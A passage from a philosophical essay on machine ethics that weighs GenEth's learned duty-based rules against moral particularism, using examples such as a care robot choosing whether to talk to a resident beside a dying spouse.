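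Imitation can still be sensible. A junior doctor who copies an experienced colleague will probably treat patients better than one who improvises. But the junior doctor has reasons to think the colleague reliable, can ask for an explanation, and may eventually disagree. When a machine learns a rule from experts, the people who use it need to assess the experts' reliability, ask for their reasons, and be able to disagree with them.

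### Features that change sides

In GenEth's rules, each duty always counts in the same direction, either for or against an action. Moral particularists deny that any such rule underlies the experts' verdicts. Pleasure, for example, is usually a reason in favour of an action, but a torturer's pleasure in the victim's pain makes the torture worse.

One reply is to describe the feature more carefully. Perhaps only innocent pleasure counts in favour of an action, and staying in lane counts only when it keeps people safe. Particularists expect such qualifications will never end. Another reply is that a rule for a single type of dilemma doesn't need features that count the same way everywhere. When a patient refuses a safe drug, preventing harm is a reason to raise the matter again, and it is hard to think of such a refusal where it would be a reason not to. A particularist can accept this and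 still warn against applying the rule to another type of dilemma.

GenEth's duty to maximise interaction shows how the dispute might arise in practice. A robot should probably talk to a resident who has been alone all day, but not to one who is sitting with a dying spouse. If the ethicist records only interaction, the two cases have the same values and opposite verdicts, so GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist can then add privacy as a feature, and the program will treat conversation as good in both cases but outweighed by privacy in the second. A particularist would reach the same verdict, but would say that conversation at the bedside has no value to outweigh.

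Suppose the robot is going to interrupt anyway, and the ethicist has to choose between a brief remark and a long chat. If the long chat scores higher on interaction and the same on privacy, GenEth must prefer it. If the ethicist prefers the brief remark, no rule with fixed directions can fit that verdict. The ethicist could still keep the rule by scoring the long chat as a greater loss of privacy, which seems reasonable here. But if ethicists have to keep adjusting the scores to fit the rule, the scores are no longer independent evidence for it.
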